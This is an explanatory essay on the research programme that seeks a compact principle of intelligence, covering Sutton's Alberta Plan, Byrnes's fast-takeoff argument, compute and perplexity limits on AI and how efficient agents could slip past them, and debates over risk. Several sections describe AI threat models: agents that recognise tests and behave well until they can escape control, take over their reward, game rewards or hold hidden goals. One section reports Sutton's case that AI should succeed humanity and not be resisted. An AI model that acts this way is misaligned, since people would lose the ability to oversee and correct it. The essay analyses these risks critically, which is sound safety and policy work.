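| Hardware to train and run one human-level agent | About one gaming graphics card |
| Time to train it, with the work done in parallel | A couple of weeks |
| Groups able to train a superintelligence | Tens of thousands |

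For comparison, he says that millions of person-years of research fill the same gap in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet humans have used this one design to develop farming, computers and rockets.

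He expects little research to remain after the discovery because of how such an agent would learn. LLMs become useful early by imitating people, but an agent that doesn't imitate has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so it will look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it can do valuable work that LLMs can't, it will already have nearly everything it needs for superintelligence. Its developers can then make it larger and faster, copy it, and merge what the copies learn. He argues that anyone who expects slower progress has to name a bottleneck that would keep the agent below superintelligence for years after it can do impressive things, and he can't think of one. The agent wouldn't need to improve its own design to make this jump, though doing so could make the jump even faster.

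The brain shows that a compact design for general intelligence exists, but not how compact it is. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which can hold two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes in all. The five pages of code that Sutton imagines would take up perhaps 15 kilobytes. If only 1% of the genome described how the brain learns, that would still be about 500 times as much information as Sutton's five pages, and working it out could take far more than 30 person-years. Our species also existed for some 300,000 years before anyone built a rocket, so the design was not enough without accumulated knowledge. Once an AI had learned to read, it could read that knowledge much faster than people produced it.

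AlphaZero is also an imperfect comparison, because it had a perfect simulator and nothing similar exists for running a company or a laboratory.

Critics also ask why nobody has already found an idea worth so much money. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in such valuable technologies, but points out that the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved despite a $1 million prize. Since he wrote this, AI has helped to prove it. The proof still took 167 years, so the example does show that an important result can stay out of reach for a long time. But the AI systems that helped were of the kind he expected to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a programmer's text editor. If such systems can also find the core of intelligence, the companies with the best LLMs will probably find it first, and the jump would be part of an acceleration people are already watching. Byrnes doubts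 that LLMs will find it, and adds that his concern is what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

### What a big world would slow down

Sutton and Javed made several remarks to Sequoia Capital that bear on Byrnes's argument, though they weren't responding to him. Javed said that there are infinitely many things to learn, so no single system could ever learn them all. On this view, someone who finds the principle would have an agent that can learn chemistry, but the agent would still need time to learn it.

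The size of the world limits what an agent can know at any one time, but it limits people too. Byrnes accepts that a new superintelligence might know nothing about cryptocurrency, but he expects that after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand the subject better than any human expert. If he is right about that speed, the size of the world would not protect people from a superintelligence.

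Javed's point that two equally complex systems can't model each other has a similar limit. It suggests that none of many comparable agents could foresee everything the others would do, which might make it harder for one of them to take control. But the point doesn't apply between people and an agent much more capable than they are. An agent can also win without a complete model of its opponent, as the adversary that beat KataGo did by finding one weakness.

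The time it takes to gain experience is a more promising candidate for the bottleneck Byrnes asks for. Twenty years is about 1,040 weeks, so 1,040 robots could in principle gather 20 years of experience in a week. Their developers would then have to combine what the robots had learned into one mind. This could be difficult, because the Alberta Plan's agent learns from a single stream, in order, and each robot would have developed its own features and options. Some lessons also can't be divided among agents. A thousand agents can't find out within a week how patients will respond to a year of treatment. A simulator could run faster than real time, but if Sutton is right that any simulation is microscopic compared with the world, the agent would be learning about a much simpler environment.

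Delays like these would slow some kinds of work much more than others. An agent that writes software or persuades people online gets results in seconds or hours, and can do many such tasks at once. Robotics and medicine might therefore advance gradually even if hacking and manipulation advanced quickly.

If Javed is right that new methods will do worse before they do better, an overnight success is less likely. But that pattern also fits Byrnes's prediction that the new kind of AI will be obscure and good only for small demonstrations until shortly before it becomes superintelligent.

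The programme's own plan gives a better reason to expect warning, because several of its steps would be valuable separately, above all continual deep learning. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could use his and Sutton's algorithms to train a new foundation model, the general-purpose kind of network behind today's chatbots, that could keep learning after training. LLM companies would have strong reason to adopt such a method. Part of the principle would then appear in ordinary products, perhaps years before anyone completed OaK. This would not happen if the parts were useless until combined, which is closer to what Byrnes expects.

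### Trends that outsiders can watch

LLM progress has been fast, but regular enough for outsiders to follow. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen at a roughly steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. METR's time horizons have also followed a fairly regular trend. A government can use such trends to make a reasonable guess about next year's models and start preparing.

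Such lines are little help in predicting which abilities will arrive when. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score on a similar chart.

The trends can also bend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed set of the company's own code. The models' error had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022. From February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI published the figures only in November, nine months after the change began. Outsiders could see the new products in the meantime, but they depended on the company to learn what was happening underneath. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve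 may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.)

An agent of the kind Byrnes describes would score close to zero on every index until it was nearly superintelligent, so there would be no earlier trend to extrapolate.

### A trillion parameters on 20 watts

Oak Lab's target of a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts would make this problem worse, because such a machine would be easy to overlook. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that "five to ten years is two orders of magnitude", based on computers doubling in efficiency every 18 months. His sum is right for ten years:

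2^(120/18) ≈ 102

For five years, it gives only:

2^(60/18) ≈ 10

If the target is ten years away, the design would have to run on about 2,000 watts today, as Sutton said, and if it is five years away, on 200. Sutton took the 18-month doubling time from Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the energy each operation takes. If energy efficiency doubled every two years instead, it would improve only 32-fold in ten years, and today's version could use no more than 640 watts.

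Javed called the target impossible with current technology, because keeping a trillion parameters in memory would alone probably take more than 20 watts. Even a limit of 2,000 watts looks difficult to meet. At two bytes each, the parameters would fill 2,000 gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws about 700 watts, so storing the parameters would take 25 chips and up to 17,500 watts. Newer chips have more memory, and developers can store parameters less precisely, but the gap between that figure and 2,000 watts is large.

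The calculations would be less of a problem than memory. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so three, drawing about 2,100 watts, could do about 3 × 10¹⁵. The streaming agent that Sharifnassab and colleagues tested needs about 46 operations per weight for each update. With a trillion weights in each of its networks, three H100s could in theory manage about 65 updates a second, which is fast enough for many robots. Oak Lab's target therefore depends heavily on better memory, or on algorithms that leave most of the weights alone most of the time.

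### Rules based on training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Compute is convenient to regulate because developers can estimate it before training, and the data centres that supply it are large, expensive and few.

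An efficient agent could learn for a lifetime without reaching the threshold. At full speed, an H100 carries out about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, and a watt is one joule per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so an agent that learned on 2,000 watts for a year would use at most:

2,000 × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 1.4 × 10¹² ≈ 9 × 10²² operations

That is less than a hundredth of the threshold, which the agent would take more than 110 years to reach. A future 20-watt machine would fall equally far below the threshold, because it would do the same number of operations with less energy. It would draw about a hundredth of the power of an electric kettle, which uses about 2,000 watts, so it would not show up in satellite images or electricity bills. Byrnes's gaming card, at about 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold.

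Nobody knows whether so little compute could produce dangerous abilities, but the human brain is some evidence that it could. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, though he stressed how uncertain this was. Over 20 years, that comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore reach adult ability with about a sixteenth of the EU's threshold.

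The European Commission can change the threshold, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of what the model can do or how many people use it. But officials first have to know that the model exists. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A year of learning on 2,000 watts uses slightly fewer operations than that, and an agent that controls a robot may not generate any of these outputs. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. Byrnes thinks superintelligence may well arrive while its developers are still testing it, with no product on sale.

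Lowering the threshold would be of limited help, because one low enough to cover a gaming card would also cover an enormous number of harmless projects. Byrnes considers it hopeless to regulate researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He thinks a group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could deliberately slow the final stage, but only by months.

Rules based on compute thresholds would still have some value if the principle turned out to be efficient. A company with a data centre could run a much larger agent than a hobbyist could, or thousands of copies of the same agent. If more compute still made systems more capable, a threshold would cover the most powerful systems but miss smaller ones. That gap would matter more if the smaller systems were already dangerous.

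### Pacing AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed watching a different number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the abilities of modern AI come mainly from training a network to predict a very large body of data. He suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Its logarithm is:

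log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as models reach scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI to a stated standard. One such standard would be having a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

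Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary on the piece, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Some of the difficulties are technical. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two equally good models each give the next word a probability of 25%, a model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39 per token, while a model that splits it into two tokens, at 50% each, averages 0.69. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party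 could deal with differences between companies by testing every model on a shared set of data. They worry more about cheating, since a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

A limit on perplexity also doesn't cover what a model learns after pre-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss (log-perplexity) but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

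In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much such a limit would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the best models' ability did overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

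Kaplan fears that companies would put the effort they saved into RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of environments for RL training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's objection applies even more strongly to the principles programme. A limit on predicting text would slow LLMs but not Oak Lab or Ineffable, so investors who wanted faster progress would have a new reason to back those two. Byrnes similarly complained that researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies of campaigns against LLMs in general, and he thinks most of these researchers sincerely believe that their work is safer.

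For an agent that never learned from text, perplexity would be meaningless or misleading. If the agent guessed evenly among 200,000 possible tokens, its log perplexity would be ln(200,000), or about 12.2. A limit applies only when the score is low enough, so the agent would appear to be far from it. AlphaZero would get the same score as a network with random weights, although it plays chess better than any human. Larsen, Lifland and Westover note that it may be unclear how to apply a limit even if a company only switches to training on another kind of text prediction.

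Developers could instead measure how well an agent predicts its own experience, but that also depends on where the agent is and what it does. A robot in a busy hospital will make larger errors than one in an empty warehouse, however intelligent they are, and either could lower its error by sitting still and facing a wall. A shared test world would make the comparison fairer, but Sutton's agents are meant for worlds larger than any that developers could build.

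The measures Kaplan wants to add would carry over better because they don't depend on how a model learned. They include its overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. But Byrnes points out that an agent that keeps learning might not understand something during a test and then figure it out later. Testers would need to know how quickly it learns unfamiliar things, as well as what it can do at the time of the test. ARC-AGI-3 begins to measure this by giving agents games without instructions.

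Larsen and colleagues favour the limit despite its gaps, because it would slow progress now and developers could improve it later. They worry mainly that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in their largest models. Someone could leak or steal those discoveries, and a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly. A learning principle that fits on a few pages would be an extreme case of this risk, since a thief could memorise it. Larsen and colleagues would prefer an agreement that also slowed research into algorithms.

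### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

Regulators could also look at what an agent's design makes it do. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed special rules for long-term planning agents, systems that prefer whichever plan they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. They were mainly concerned about RL agents that maximise reward far into the future because, as Cohen had argued earlier with Hutter and Osborne, such an agent may gain by taking control of its reward and keeping people from interfering.

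They argue that nobody can reliably test whether a very capable agent of this kind is safe. Giving it a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous, but a test without one may be uninformative, because the agent could recognise the test and behave well until a real opportunity comes. They conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should control the resources needed to make them.

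The Alberta Plan's agent fits their definition closely. Several steps of the plan use average reward, which gives distant rewards as much weight as near ones, so the agent's horizon is unlimited. The rule would apply whether or not the agent had learned from text, and inspectors could check for a long horizon by reading the code. It would still allow short-sighted agents, such as those trained with MONA.

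Deciding which agents are "sufficiently capable" is harder. Since tests can't settle this, Cohen and colleagues would have regulators infer it largely from the resources used in training. That works if dangerous agents need a lot of compute, but an efficient principle would reduce how much they need. Regulators couldn't rely on the definition alone, because it also covers the agent that Sutton and colleagues trained in a building of 72 squares. A rule strict enough to stop an efficient agent early would have to cover many student projects. If regulators instead waited for signs of danger, they would have at most two years to act, by Byrnes's estimate, and perhaps no time at all.

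## What do the programme's leaders say about the risks, and how are they answered?

Sutton thinks people exaggerate the dangers of AI. He expects it to eventually take over from humanity as the most powerful intelligence on Earth, and he opposes controlling it centrally in the name of safety. David Silver and Andrew Barto are more cautious, and both signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sutton's critics accept much of his forecast but object to the conclusions he draws from it.

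### The argument for succession

In 2022 Sutton was already urging researchers to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence, according to Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022). When he spoke to Patel in September 2025, he gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
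2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI, or to people who have augmented themselves with it. He told Patel that this could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to feel positive about it. He regards designed minds as the next great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as alien and horrifying.

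Sutton went further at a University of Toronto conference in 2023, Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He argued that it might be right to treat some AIs as citizens rather than tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. He said they might eventually assert themselves as humanity's "successors", and that people shouldn't resist their rise. He did not extend this freedom to systems such as self-driving cars.

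### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true, but countries that disagree about almost everything can still agree on a particular danger. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrict, because those chemicals had few manufacturers and good substitutes, while a learning principle a few pages long would be easy to copy and hard to detect. The premise is a good reason to doubt that a total ban would last, but not to assume that governments can't agree on anything.

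The second premise is plausible because brains show that intelligence is possible, but "eventually" leaves the date open. In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*, Sutton put the chance of human-like AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Succession could also go very differently depending on whether researchers find out how to give an agent safe goals before or after they can build a superintelligent one.

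The third premise combines the claim that superintelligence is possible with the claim that people will choose to build it. The first claim has wide support, including from some of the people most opposed to Sutton's conclusion. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues argue in *The Problem* (2025) that nothing stops AI at the human level and that the expected result of building superintelligence with present methods is human extinction. But they think a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could prevent this. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan criticises the claim that superintelligence is inevitable as a story that technology "prophets" promote together with the idea that only they can keep people safe.

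In 2023, Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* reported that Sutton also distinguishes "Tool AI", such as ChatGPT, from "Agent AI", which pursues its own goals. He said that tools don't turn into agents by chance, because "it takes a lot of work". If so, this counts against inevitability, since the people who do that work can decide whether to do it, and in what order.

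The fourth premise doesn't reliably hold among people. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb, for example, didn't get to control it. The premise fits differences between species better, since the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on human decisions. Many people who fear an AI takeover rely on the same premise. If it's true, people have a strong reason to care about what the most intelligent beings will want, and to do so before those beings have power.

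"Inevitable" is too strong a word for a conclusion that rests on four premises that are only likely. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 66% (0.9⁴). The real figure could be higher because the premises aren't independent, since rivalry between countries makes it more likely that someone will build superintelligence.

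Even if succession were certain, that wouldn't settle when it happens or what the successors are like. Patel accepted all four premises and still wasn't reassured. He said people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they knew it would be Nazis, even though Nazis were human. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over who runs their country or controls nuclear weapons. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change, and he warned against feeling entitled to decide the whole future.

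Patel then compared AIs to children, saying that parents shouldn't plan a child's whole career but can teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton questioned whether there are values that everyone shares, then added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That is hard to reconcile with an inevitable succession, because people can refuse a voluntary change. They could do so only if the AIs respected their refusal or lacked the power to override it.

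### The charge of a false choice

Byrnes makes a related criticism in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks Sutton sees a choice only between building superintelligence as fast as possible, which may well lead to human extinction, and setting up a permanent worldwide dictatorship to prevent anyone from ever building it. Byrnes calls this an "outrageously false dichotomy", because people could also try to build a superintelligence that wants to treat them well. They could begin by writing down a specific reward function and inviting others to find its faults.

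Sutton denies that he is "arguing in favor of human extinction", but Byrnes reads him as describing extinction as a likely part of the future he hopes for. Byrnes's explanation is that Sutton thinks extinction would be bad, but prefers the risk of it to the supposed alternative, a permanent dictatorship. Byrnes therefore considers him mistaken rather than someone who wants humanity to die out. Some of Sutton's own remarks are much more hopeful than this reading implies. In the 2023 talk that Taproot Edmonton reported, he suggested that fears of extinction were unfounded, and predicted that good and bad things would go on happening, "but mostly good things".

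The charge is a fair criticism of the options Sutton discusses, but the third option doesn't exist yet, as Byrnes admits. He adds that even a good plan could fail if developers ignored it or were racing each other. If superintelligence becomes possible before anyone has a plan, people will have to choose between taking the risk and waiting. They could wait without a permanent ban or a world dictatorship, but they would need some way to stop the least patient developer.

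### Cooperation without a common purpose

Sutton's alternative to central control is decentralised cooperation, in which agents with different goals work together because each gains, as people do when they trade. In *The future of AI*, presented at the University of California, Los Angeles, in February 2026, Sutton (2026) urged people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety", in AI as in human politics. He had already argued in Toronto that AIs and people wouldn't need perfectly matching values, since people live together without them.

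A good argument for this is that an authority powerful enough to control all AI could abuse that power, and its mistakes would affect everyone. With many independent agents, some could resist one that behaved badly.

But cooperation between selfish agents depends on how powerful they are. Byrnes points out that Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but often gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Some Europeans made treaties and later broke them.

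An example with invented numbers shows why the balance of power matters. Suppose a strong group gains 3 from trading with a weak one and could gain 10 by seizing everything. If it would lose 8 in the fight, seizing everything would net only 2, so it trades. If it becomes so strong that it would lose only 1, seizing everything would net 9, and self-interest no longer protects the weak group.

The strong group's goals could still protect the weak group. Byrnes notes that working-age people could kill their pets and retired parents and take their possessions, but they don't want to. If the strong group disliked harming the weak one enough to count it as a loss of 10, it would go on trading even if it would lose nothing else by fighting. AIs would therefore still need suitable goals under decentralised cooperation, unless people can keep up with their power.

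Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the stage with Sutton in Toronto, replied to such comparisons by saying that there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, according to Rifat. Sutton agreed, and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas's claim may be true of deliberate extermination, but people have driven many animals to extinction without meaning to. The first settlers of New Zealand wiped out the moa, a giant flightless bird, by hunting it for food.

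The Europeans in Byrnes's analogy had better weapons than the people they conquered, and their diseases killed enormous numbers of people, but they weren't smarter, so the analogy doesn't depend on a difference in intelligence. It shows that mutually beneficial trade doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't show how likely AIs are to behave like conquerors. Unlike the Europeans, AIs will have goals that people helped to shape, though this is an advantage only if people can shape them well.

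### Is the fear prejudice?

Sutton thinks much of the fear comes from treating AI as an alien "other". In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he said these AIs "don't even exist yet" and asked whether the threat was a property of the AIs or something people were projecting onto them. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said the fear was "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". He told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line", that he disliked the term "AI safety", and that he most feared AI becoming a scapegoat for the world's problems.

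Prejudice and self-interest probably explain some of the fear. But Byrnes replies that people can reason about machines that don't exist yet, as Sutton does when he predicts what experience-based agents will be able to do. Predictions about those agents' goals can start from the same algorithms. Researchers have already observed agents gaming their rewards and learning the wrong goals, so the worry isn't based only on unfamiliarity.

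Motives can be questioned on both sides, since a company that sells safety may benefit from public fear, and one raising money to build superintelligence may benefit if people aren't worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Someone with a financial interest in a claim may still be right.

Sutton takes a similar danger seriously when the potential victim is an AI. He described to Patel a digital mind that sends out copies of itself to learn and then absorbs what they bring back. That information could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and destroy the original mind. He expects this to become a major cybersecurity problem. But if an advanced AI can't easily tell whether a copy of itself has acquired hidden goals, people will presumably find it at least as hard to tell what goals an unfamiliar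 AI has.

### Calls to give the risk priority

In 2023, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another winner of the 2018 Turing Award, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, they were among 25 experts who called on world leaders to do more about the risks of AI. The University of Oxford (2024) reported that only an estimated 1–3% of publications on AI concerned safety.

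Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The same article reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

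Such figures are personal judgements. Bensinger and colleagues note that in April 2024 Hinton had put the risk above 50%. But the case for giving the risk priority doesn't depend on a high figure. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 1% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Even if Sutton is right that many people exaggerate the danger, it could still deserve far more attention than it gets. To show otherwise, he would need evidence that the probability is extremely small, which the succession argument doesn't provide.

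### Openness and misuse

Sutton told Yicai in July 2026 that the more widely knowledge spreads, the more people benefit from it, and that transparency about advanced technology reduces the risk of misuse. This argument has some merit, because when work is published, outsiders can find faults in it and no single company or government can keep a dangerous advantage to itself.

Openness reduces misuse overall only if it helps defenders more than attackers. When researchers publish a flaw in a program, its developer can repair it, but there would be no equivalent repair for a published recipe for a powerful agent that runs on cheap hardware, and nobody could withdraw the recipe. Sutton told BetaKit that he wouldn't work on military AI and that people "shouldn't be eager to make force-projecting AI", but he can't prevent an army from using a general principle of intelligence once he publishes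 it.

The patents that Oak Lab plans wouldn't solve this problem. A patent gives a company the legal right to stop others from using an invention, but patent offices publish the details. That legal right may deter a competitor, but it won't deter a criminal or a hostile government.

### Safety as a distraction

According to 黄, Sutton told an audience at Tsinghua on 3 December 2026 that understanding intelligence and creating something smarter than people was the greatest intellectual achievement in history, and that even running a trillion-dollar company was small by comparison. He advised researchers pursuing this not to let commercial applications, specialist knowledge or the search for optimal solutions distract them. He then added safety, privacy and interpretability to the list of distractions.

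In context, this is advice about how to concentrate on a hard scientific problem. It doesn't mean that safety is unimportant. A researcher whose agent moves around a grid of 72 squares has few safety problems to solve, and the field also needs some people to work on basic questions.

It is much weaker as advice for the whole programme. Early design decisions can affect safety later. For example, Everitt and Hutter's design, which weakens the incentive to tamper with reward, would be easier to adopt at the start than to build into a finished agent. And if researchers treat interpretability as a distraction, they give up much of the safety advantage that understanding is supposed to bring.

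### Silver and Barto

Silver's public position is closer to Hinton's than to Sutton's. He signed the 2023 statement, and on a DeepMind podcast in 2025 he said that "an enormous amount of research" was still needed before rewards that adapt to human feedback would be safe. In a paper that year, he and Sutton also acknowledged that people may have fewer chances to intervene when agents act by themselves for long periods, and that AI may become harder to interpret as it moves away from human ways of thinking. Sutton rarely sounds so cautious in his talks.

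When Ineffable launched in April 2026, Silver promised to give away all the money he makes from his shares in it, which could be several billion dollars, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). He told one of its investors that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity", as Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* reports. The pledge gives him less financial reason to take risks, but it doesn't change what his investors want or the pressure to be first. Neither the pledge nor the slogan explains how to make a superlearner safe.

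Byrnes criticises Silver more harshly. He welcomes Silver's support for the statement but says that "talk is cheap", and he accuses Silver of proposing ideas whose faults alignment researchers had known for years. He asks Silver to work on safety as thoroughly as he worked on AlphaGo, or as he would if he were developing a very cheap way to enrich uranium. Byrnes was responding to a short passage in a paper and some podcast remarks, a year before Ineffable launched, so his criticism isn't evidence of how the company approaches safety now.

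Barto, who developed reinforcement learning with Sutton, used the publicity around their Turing Award in March 2025 to criticise AI companies. "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice," he told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment*. He compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. According to heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, both men also criticised the pace of the companies' race. But Sutton's best-known remark from the interview was more reassuring. He said that many things are going wrong in the world, but "too much intelligence is not one of them".

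Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) reports that Barto and Sutton both considered current fears overblown, though Barto expected AI to improve people's lives "assuming sufficient caution is taken". Barto also signed the 2023 statement, which is consistent with his view because a person can think a danger unlikely and still want governments to reduce it.

Barto differs from Sutton most clearly on alignment and on the aim of the research. In Brodsky's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, he calls alignment "a non-trivial problem" and admits, "I don't have a prescription for it." He says designers must specify rewards carefully so that a system doesn't find some unexpected and harmful way to earn them. He also sees no use in making human-level intelligence a goal, which he distinguishes from trying to understand how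 human intelligence works. His position shows that someone can value the programme's science without wanting to build the successor Sutton hopes for.

### What a laboratory's attitude can change

A leader's opinions influence how many people a laboratory hires to work on safety, what it tests before release, whether it lets outsiders examine its systems, and whether it would stop after a worrying result. A laboratory whose founder considers safety a distraction is likely to take fewer of these precautions unless someone else there insists on them. The founders' views are especially influential at Oak Lab because its team is small.

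The same opinions don't affect the incentives of a finished agent. If an OaK agent could earn more reward by deceiving people, it would have that incentive whether Sutton or Hinton had designed it. Silver's signature doesn't make Ineffable's reward any safer, and Sutton's dislike of "doomers" isn't evidence that OaK would be dangerous. A laboratory's level of concern doesn't determine whether its agent is dangerous, because a worried laboratory may not know how to build a safe agent and a careless one may build an agent too weak to do damage.

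Sutton's commitment to openness makes his own attitude matter even less. If Openmind publishes a principle that works, other laboratories will build agents from it, with their own rewards and testing standards.

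## Could research into intelligence be directed so that it lowers the risk?

Researchers could probably lower the risk somewhat by working out how to make an agent care about people before anyone works out how to make one extremely capable. Several programmes attempt something like this, but none has yet found a way to make a very capable agent safe. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, objects that a deep understanding of intelligence will be dangerous whatever its discoverers intend. Astera also funds Byrnes, whose work is the closest safety-minded counterpart to Sutton's.

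### Innate drives before learning

In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The learning part includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes largely ready-made from the genome. It supplies innate drives, which play the role of the reward function in RL. On this account, squirrels and people learn in broadly similar ways, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards high status. (Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.)

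The steering part can't rely on what the rest of the brain has learned. For example, a mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead because it may be a diving bird. The mouse's visual cortex might learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. The brainstem therefore has its own crude detector, wired to the escape response. Compassion is hard to explain this way, since no crude detector could recognise that a friend in another city has lost her job.

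An AI would need some innate drives to become intelligent. Byrnes expects developers to include curiosity, and perhaps an interest in human speech, so that the agent doesn't spend its time finding patterns in clouds. But an AI could become intelligent without compassion. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and still understand the world well. Developers could therefore build a very capable agent whose main drive was to increase a company's bank balance.

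For this reason, Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, hopes that researchers will work out the steering part first, ideally long before the learning part. If the learning part came first, developers would have powerful learning algorithms but wouldn't know how to add compassion, even if they wanted to. Neuroscience is moving in that order. According to Byrnes, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the parts that learn. The cortex is probably also easier to understand, because it repeats similar units, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Recent atlases of brain cells are consistent with this, showing the greatest variety of neurons deep in the brain, in places like the hypothalamus, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons.

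Byrnes thinks connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, could help change the order. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, which Sutton would call contents, and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned. Much of the wiring in the steering part is innate, so a map would show the drives' circuits directly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against much of the research into copying brains, but accepts that connectomics may do more good than harm.

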